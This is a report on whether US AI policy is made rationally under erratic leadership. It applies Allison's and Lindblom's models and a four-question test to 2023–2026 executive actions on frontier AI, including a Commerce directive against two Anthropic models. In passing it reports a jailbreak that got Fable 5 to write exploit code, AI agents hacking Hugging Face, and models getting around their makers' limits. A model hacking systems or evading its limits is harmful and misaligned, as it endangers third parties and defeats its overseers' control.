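# Can AI policy be made rationally under erratic executive leadership?

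## What would count as rational AI policy, and what makes leadership erratic?

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, presidential orders, purchases and informal agreements through which a government influences how companies build AI and how people use it. In the United States, the president and the executive departments make much of this policy without waiting for Congress, so they can adopt and reverse it quickly. Can a government make sound decisions about advanced AI when the chief executive changes course abruptly and departments pursue their own policies?

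Timing makes the question more pressing for AI than for most fields. If transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) arrives soon, many of the most important decisions could fall to one president within a four-year term. Some of those decisions will be hard to reverse. A later administration can lift a tariff, but it cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once people around the world have downloaded them.

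### Three meanings of "rational"

People who call a policy rational may mean that it had good results, that it served consistent goals, or that its makers weighed the evidence and alternatives before choosing. These meanings differ, because a careless decision can turn out well by luck, and a government can pursue one goal for years without checking whether its measures work.

Citizens ultimately care about results, but results are a poor guide early on because they can take years to appear, and nobody can observe what a different policy would have done. Consistency is easier to see, but a government that learns something important should sometimes change its means, and occasionally its goals. A sound process is easier to check at the time, since outsiders can often find out whether officials gathered evidence, compared options, heard from people with relevant knowledge and gave reasons.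 Such a process doesn't guarantee a good result, but it probably improves the odds.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a textbook example of such a process. President Kennedy assembled a committee that spent most of a week comparing six responses to the Soviet missiles: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a naval blockade. The air strike became less attractive when the Air Force said it could not guarantee destroying every missile. The blockade also had serious drawbacks, but it left the next move to the Soviet leader and kept stronger measures in reserve. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, gave this account and then argued that such accounts leave out a great deal because they treat a government as one person.

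### Who is deciding

Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, called the usual account Model I, or the rational policy model. Analysts who use it picture the nation as a single actor that has one set of goals and picks the option whose consequences rank highest. When the nation acts, they conclude that it must have had a goal the action served. This also makes consistency a weak standard, because a determined analyst can find some goal that fits almost any series of actions.

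Model II replaces the single actor with a loose alliance of large organisations, each following its own standard procedures. An organisation's actions depend mostly on its existing routines. Allison compared this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play but the players carry out manoeuvres they have already rehearsed. Leaders at the top can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what these organisations do.

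In Model III, policy results from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power. The outcome may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

Allison used a game of chess to show how the models differ. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect that separate organisations are moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players are bargaining over each move. Anyone watching AI policy from outside faces the same difficulty. Suppose one department restricts a company's model in the same month that another department buys it. The president may have changed course in between, each department may have followed its usual procedure, or the two decisions may be a compromise between rival officials. The public record would look much the same in all these cases, but the remedies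 would be quite different.

Allison's models have had serious critics. In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Bendor and Hammond credited Allison with making explicit what earlier studies had only implied, but concluded that the models need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he contended that the new edition failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The models are probably more useful as a reminder to look for causes in more than one place than as theories that predict what a government will do.

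### The case for small steps

A standard of sound process can also be too strict for anyone to meet. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. To decide fully rationally, the administrator would list every value at stake, including full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. The administrator would then work out how much of each value to trade for a given amount of every other, and compare all possible policies, from strict central control to abolishing all public controls. Nobody can do this, so a real administrator picks a fairly simple goal, such as stable prices, weighs it against one or two others and ignores the rest for the time being.

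Lindblom thought it was usually better for officials to compare a few options close to existing policy, take a small step, see what happens and adjust. People who disagree about ultimate values can often agree on a small step, and a mistake does limited damage.

Frequent change is therefore not in itself a sign of bad policy. A government that requires testing of AI models, finds the tests too slow and shortens them is doing roughly what Lindblom recommended. Large swings in policy are more worrying, especially when nobody has learned anything in between.

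Later scholars have accepted Lindblom's criticism more readily than his remedy. According to Bendor's *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing* (2015), the evidence that human cognition is limited and that conflicting preferences affect policy has grown stronger since 1959, while small steps have a mixed record as a strategy. Pal's *Assessing Incrementalism* (2011) examined five assumptions behind the theory. The assumption that policymakers can repair or reverse a small step after taking it matters a great deal for AI, and research on path dependence, in which early choices close off later ones, gives reason to doubt it. Muddling through seems a reasonable way to design a reporting rule for AI companies but a much weaker guide to a decision that nobody can reverse.

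### A test for erratic leadership

The following terms help separate learning from mere instability. A reversal is a change that undoes an earlier policy, whatever the reason. A revision is a change that policymakers make because of new evidence and explain by citing that evidence. Some reversals are also revisions. Policy volatility is the frequency and size of policy changes that circumstances do not explain. Leadership is erratic when it keeps producing such changes. "Erratic" here describes a record of decisions, not a leader's mind or character.

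Four questions, put to each decision, make the idea easier to apply:

1. Did the government state a reason?
2. Was there new evidence?
3. Did the decision-maker consult the responsible bodies?
4. Could those affected have predicted the decision?

American courts already put some of these questions to federal agencies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), which concerned swearing on live television. For years the Federal Communications Commission had indicated that it would not act against a single passing expletive, but in 2004 it changed that policy. Broadcasters challenged the change, and an appeals court found the Commission's reasoning inadequate, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so and have good reasons for the new policy, but need not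 prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must give a fuller explanation when it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or when people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

The Commission's decision does fairly well on the four questions. The Commission gave reasons and openly said that its earlier rulings were no longer good law. It had little new evidence, except that broadcasters could now bleep out a word more easily, and no study of the harm to children. The Court saw no point in demanding data that nobody could obtain. The same reasoning applies to AI, where officials must often act before good evidence exists. On consultation, the full Commission reviewed its staff's original ruling and later went back to hear the broadcasters' objections. On predictability, the Commission accepted that the network in the 2004 case had lacked fair notice, and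 it imposed no penalty.

A later case had the opposite outcome. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the Department of Homeland Security from ending DACA, a programme that shields from deportation many people who came to the United States as children. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) reported that the department lost because it had not considered the option of ending benefits such as work permits while keeping the protection from deportation, and had not asked whether people had legitimately relied on the programme. Yeatman, in *Taking a Hard Look at DHS v. Regents of the University of California*, described the ruling's immediate effect on legal doctrine as the rise of reliance interests.

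Presidents face looser rules. Under a 1962 order by President Kennedy, a draft executive order (a president's written instruction to the executive branch) goes to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, and then to the attorney general for legal review. The budget office also circulates the draft to interested agencies, and a typical order goes through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. But Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, noted that skipping the procedure has no legal consequence and that presidents have issued important orders without it. Courts cannot review the president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind both the television and DACA rulings, but they can review what agencies do to carry out an order. For presidential decisions, the four questions are therefore a standard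 of good practice rather than a legal requirement.

The answers need careful interpretation because governments sometimes have good reason to act in secret or by surprise, as Kennedy's did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A stated reason may also not be the real one, and consultation may leave no public trace. A single "no" therefore proves little, though a long run of them across unrelated decisions is much harder to explain in these ways.

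### How easily each instrument comes undone

The damage an erratic leader can do depends partly on a policy's legal form. The table ranks the main American policy instruments from hardest to easiest to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Votes in both chambers, and a two-thirds majority in each to overcome a veto |
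| Regulation | The agency that issued it, or Congress | Usually public notice, a comment period and possible review in court |
| Executive order | The current president or any later one | A drafting procedure that the president can skip |
| Letter to one company | The department that sent it | Mostly the department's own practice |
| Voluntary agreement | Usually either side | Reputation and goodwill |
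| Public statement | The speaker | Embarrassment |

The top half of the ranking follows advice that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) gave in November 2016, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. A new president can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders and tell department heads to withdraw guidance documents. Repealing a regulation takes longer because agencies generally have to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one, although the law allows some exceptions, according to the CRS report *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. A president cannot repeal a statute without Congress.

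Presidents can reverse each other's executive orders for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of a change of party in the White House, so contractors could have anticipated it, and it was not erratic in the sense above.

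The order of the bottom three rows depends more on judgement. The most important letters for AI are "is-informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a given item or transaction. The company may have no public text to consult before the letter arrives, and its competitors may never see the letter.

Durability can be a drawback, because a bad statute is as hard to remove as a good one. And if Congress has left the important choices to a department, policy can change erratically even while the statute stays in place for decades.

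### Who makes AI policy, and where it splits

No single American body is in charge of AI. These are the main federal ones:

- The White House sets priorities, issues executive orders and tells agencies how to buy and use AI.
- The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and other technology.
- CAISI, a small centre within Commerce that took the name CAISSI in 2026, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.
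- The Pentagon buys and uses AI for the military, and can shut a company out of defence contracts by designating it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, studies how AI affects cybersecurity and espionage.
- The Treasury watches for risks to the financial system and restricts some American investment in Chinese AI.
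- The Justice Department defends federal policy in court, enforces competition law and can challenge state laws on AI.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive claims and unfair business practices, including those of AI companies.

These bodies have very unequal influence. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts in 2026. The contracts had a total potential value of $91.8 billion, about $90 billion of it from the Defense Department. A change of mind at the Pentagon can therefore matter more to an AI company than a new policy at most other agencies combined.

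This imbalance suggests that policy can fragment between departments. The Biden administration set up a Chief AI Officers Council in 2024 to coordinate the agencies. The Trump administration kept the council but refocused it on adopting AI faster. Denford and colleagues think that agencies may now move at different speeds. They base this on official documents and the careers of the council's members, so it is more a forecast of how the agencies will behave than a finding.

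Policy can also fragment between the branches of government. Congress can cancel the legal effect of an executive order if the order rests on powers Congress gave the president, and a court can stop a department from carrying out an order. Whether these divisions make policy steadier depends partly on whether each body can block the others or only act on its own.

The remaining split is between Washington and the states, several of which have passed their own AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to curb those laws. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, but this generally requires a statute or a valid regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, though it can direct federal lawyers to sue the state.

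## How has the White House's position on AI changed since 2023?

Since 2023 the White House has made AI policy mostly through executive orders, memoranda, voluntary agreements and public statements. Joe Biden required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump ended that policy in January 2025 and signalled that the government would not interfere with the industry. In mid-2026 Trump began to build a voluntary system of testing and audits, though he abruptly changed course several times.

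### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it the most comprehensive American AI policy up to that time. The order set principles for federal agencies. It also obliged companies to hand over safety test results, although much of it rested on voluntary commitments, according to the AFP report in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

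The order lasted just under fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, arguing that it regulated too heavily and held back American companies in a global race. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Order 14179 mainly required officials to write an action plan and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The review mattered because revoking an executive order does not by itself cancel the rules and guidance agencies have already issued under it.

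The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, calling for faster innovation and fewer regulatory barriers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, traced its approach to the belief that the United States was in a race, chiefly with China, and would win by leaving companies alone. Also in July, Trump signed an order to keep AI models with ideological biases out of the federal government, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the plan and both orders as parts of one programme.

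Up to this point the policy was fairly easy to follow, and even people who think it was mistaken need not consider it erratic. The president disagreed with his predecessor from the other party, said so, and acted on that disagreement for more than a year.

### The order that Trump cancelled

In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, introduced Mythos, a model better than any before it at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic feared that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure, so the company limited access to the U.S. government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions. When Anthropic tried to give more organizations access, the White House reportedly blocked the expansion on national security grounds.

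Kahn (2026) described this in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. The government looked less closely at the release of an almost equally capable model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. An administration that opposed AI regulation was therefore already deciding, without written rules, who could use a particular model.

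A draft executive order would have set out a procedure. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text, most of which concerned the government's own computers. Agencies would have had to strengthen their defences within 30 days, hire more cybersecurity specialists, and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The part that drew the most attention dealt with frontier models. Within 60 days, several agencies would develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified. A developer could ask the government whether its model qualified, and could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and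 the government would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could fix weaknesses early.

No company had to take part. The drafters even added a clause stating that the section did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

Officials from several departments had negotiated the wording for weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March, attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the testing system. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed a letter pressing for mandatory testing.

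On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks had phoned the president that morning without White House staff knowing. Sacks argued that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow the release of American models and help China, and that a later administration might make the review compulsory.

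Trump gave reporters a similar explanation, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

Accounts conflict on who else intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called a similar report in the Washington Post false and said that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken with Trump only after that decision. Semafor reported that the objectors had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Politico gave a more mundane reason for the decision, which Gizmodo repeated. It reported that some chief executives,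 who had a day's notice, could not attend and planned to send deputies.

The objections to the draft had some substance. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who thought the order worthwhile, accepted that a company that waited 90 days would release its models later than a rival that did not. They also wondered whether CAISI had enough staff to review every model, since developers had recently released six in three months. A secret NSA threshold and a government role in choosing partners would let officials favour some companies over others.

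Their main complaint was that the White House had handled these trade-offs without a reliable process for resolving disagreements about frontier AI, so a late call could undo weeks of work. Cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access to models through private arrangements whose terms varied from case to case.

### What changed in twelve days

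On 2 June Trump privately signed Order 14409, which has the same title as the cancelled order. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows the May draft almost word for word. Pompilio (2026) called the two nearly identical in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The government's period of access fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Agencies would now consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian Commerce Department body that houses CAISI, through the commerce secretary instead of directly.

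All the features that had worried Sacks in principle survived. The government would still set the threshold, help choose the trusted partners and run a voluntary system that a later president could try to make compulsory. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps prevailed on delay but had lost the larger dispute.

In the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to other trusted partners, though summaries often describe them as a period before public release. If a company gives partners early access and waits before a general release, the government could have the model for considerably longer than 30 days before the public does.

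Accounts differ on how far the order departed from earlier policy. The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?* notes that Politico called it a sea change, while The Atlantic called it "relatively toothless" because most major developers already had testing agreements with the government. The article also cites Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who said that Biden's officials had already been running voluntary tests before release.

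All three descriptions are partly right. Order 14409 is weaker than Biden's order in that it doesn't require companies to report their safety tests, but it goes further by bringing the NSA and classified tests into a process that Biden had left to a civilian agency. It also clearly departed from the Action Plan's emphasis on removing barriers.

The White House did not present the order as a change of course, which makes it harder to count as a revision. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

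The threshold's secrecy also makes things difficult for companies, because the NSA could move it without anyone outside a small group knowing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposed that independent research centres assess the standards and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

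### The national security memorandum

Trump signed a second AI document that week, a memorandum to the military and intelligence agencies called NSPM-11. The official record in the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates it to 5 June, though some accounts give 6 June. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum, NSM-25, that had stayed in place for the first sixteen months of Trump's term.

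The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy advanced models from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

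These clauses followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The memorandum also requires testing before and during use, and forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from this text. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Klare saw a more cautious approach, citing the testing requirements and the limits on surveillance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with Biden's memorandum than change (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*), but he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

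Horowitz's reading seems closest to the text. Both administrations wanted the military to use AI under accountable commanders, and a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little unless someone other than the user decides what is lawful. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, noted that the memorandum leaves open who decides this and argued that Congress should settle the question.

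The new procedures did not end case-by-case decisions. That same month, the government imposed and then withdrew an export directive against two Anthropic models (see the next section).

### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they shared the concern.

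Trump first responded on Sunday by blaming "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, though he also said that "we can put guardrails", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But by Monday 14 September, he was writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to the Associated Press report in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. In the same series of posts, he said that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

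On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology leaders. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI) then signed a one-page agreement, the White House accord. Trump signed it too, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and a review by each company's board. They also promised to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord is therefore voluntary, which places it near the bottom of the earlier ranking of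 policy instruments.

A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents, as far as the law allows. The stated reason was that the old name no longer adequately described what the systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which printed the order, linked it to public hostility to AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

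The order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition, which includes quite ordinary software, until Congress or the president adopts another. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so a federal document about "SI risk" could now concern either that kind of AI or ordinary software. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition.

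### The Super Intelligence Force and its reporting line

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders Trump named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They were to report to the president and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

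The Force adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published on the conservative news site RedState, reported that the Force had asked the president's science council to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. Sacks, whose call stopped the May order, was the council's co-chair when the debate over Amodei's essay broke out in September. He may therefore help write the evidence for the next policy, this time through a recognised channel.

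The Force reports to the White House chief of staff, a post Wiles no longer holds. On 6 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, the White House (2026) announced that Stephen Miller would succeed her. Miller was due to start on 9 November, according to Anews' *Trump names Stephen Miller his new chief of staff* (2026).

If the reporting line is unchanged, the Force now answers to Trump and Miller. Miller is best known for his work on immigration, the Associated Press noted in *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (Boston 25 News). Wiles had a reputation for bringing discipline to Trump's operation. She had also commented publicly on AI policy. When Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested in May that AI models might need approval, as new drugs do, Wiles responded online that the president was not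 in the business of picking winners and losers.

Early in November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are consistent if the guardrails are voluntary, as they are in the accord.

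The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its own board meet to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. No joint board will oversee all six companies, and the White House statement includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

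### The four questions applied

The table applies the earlier test for erratic leadership to the main changes. The answers are based on the public record, so "unclear" means officials may have consulted others without anyone reporting it.

| Change | Reason stated? | New evidence? | Responsible bodies consulted? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | Yes | Little; mainly a different view of regulation | Unclear | Yes, after a change of party |
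| May order cancelled, 21 May 2026 | Yes, briefly | None made public | No; a private call overtook weeks of negotiation | No |
| Order 14409 signed, 2 June | Partly; nothing on why Trump now accepted the plan | Yes since 2025, none known since 21 May | Yes, on almost all of the text | The direction, but not the date |
| National security memorandum, 5 June | Yes | Yes, the Anthropic dispute and newer models | Unclear | Partly |
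| Guardrails dismissed, 14 September | Yes, competition with China | Yes, but it pointed the other way | Unclear | No, after the previous day's remark |
| White House accord, 29 September | Yes | The July hack, already known on 14 September | Companies yes, departments unclear | No |
| AI renamed, 29 September | Yes | Little | Unclear | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Yes | As for the accord | Unclear | Yes; Trump had said that an AI chief was coming |

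Trump nearly always gave a reason, so the first question barely separates good decisions from bad ones. The decisions failed most often on predictability. The cancellation in May did worst, because it clearly failed on both consultation and predictability and had no public evidence to justify it. Some of the other entries are debatable. For example, the remarks of 14 September were social media posts that changed no rule, so they probably deserve less weight than a signed order.

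### Whoever called last, or a response to new dangers?

Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the May episode that American AI policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They argued that only Congress could make AI policy stable under such a president. The Atlantic similarly wrote that the administration's positions had been inconsistent, if not incoherent, almost from the start.

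In Klare's more favourable account, a hands-off policy looked reasonable in early 2025, and then the facts changed. Mythos showed that a commercial model could find dangerous flaws in other people's software, and experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to have similar models soon. There was also evidence of models getting around limits set by their makers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defends Order 14409 on similar grounds in a one-page document, arguing that the newest models can find unknown vulnerabilities and carry out complex attacks with very little human help. A government that began testing models in response to these developments would be learning from new evidence.

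Trump signed the order on 2 June with the draft almost intact. This counts against the strongest form of the claim Frazier and Rozenshtein had published a week earlier, that the last caller decides policy. A faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still wanted the order, and the text the departments had negotiated was ready when Trump returned to it. This looks much like the bargaining in Allison's Model III. The call from Sacks delayed the order by twelve days and may also have shortened the access period from 90 days to 30, although companies were already pressing for a cut.

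Klare's explanation fits the events of September less well. The attack on Hugging Face had strengthened the case for caution, yet Trump called the danger a hoax two months later, then signed a safety accord fifteen days after that. The administration had also cut large parts of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Order 14409 made responsible for protecting civilian networks. Those cuts are hard to explain if worry about cyberattacks was driving policy.

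Public opinion may explain the accord better than either account. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) noted that AI had become a political liability before the midterms, with many voters worried about jobs, schools and data centres. Responding to voters is a legitimate reason to change course. A concession made for an election might not outlast it, but the meeting on 3 December, a month after the vote, is some evidence that this one has.

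New capabilities probably explain why the administration moved towards testing and audits, while access to the president better explains when it did so and on what terms. A company following the technical news in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have guessed that some kind of federal testing was coming. But it could not have known whether the government would want its model for 90 days, 30 days or not at all, which matters a great deal when planning a release.

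## How was the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models made and undone?

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Order 14409, which set up a voluntary testing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Commerce let selected partners use one of them again on 26 June and ended the controls on 30 June. Reporters have reconstructed the episode in unusual detail, but the people involved still disagree about important parts of it.

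Anthropic had launched the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards against misuse the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws.

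### The warning from Amazon

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

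Other accounts differ. PBS dated Jassy's warning to Friday. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. The blogger thezvi collected two more versions in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broad concerns about frontier models and had not focused on Anthropic. WIRED reported that he called Bessent only after failing to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The content of the call matters more than its date, because an order against one company was an odd response if Jassy was mainly worried about frontier models in general.

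Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper.

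### How much notice Anthropic had

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. An administration official said the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By the company's account, the order came a little over four hours after the first complaint. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

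The two sides disagree most sharply over whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, the presidential adviser whose call had stopped the May executive order, wrote that Amodei dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The two sides also disagree about where Amodei was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had told the administration that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The company's side denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

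Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and did not take the model down by the deadline. Officials who had just called it a national security threat could easily have taken that as a refusal, even if the company was willing to work on a fix.

Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had claimed only that Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected. A written approval procedure would have left a record of whether the government approved the release.

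### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export certain goods, software and technology. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an export control expert who said that Commerce had never used this power before.

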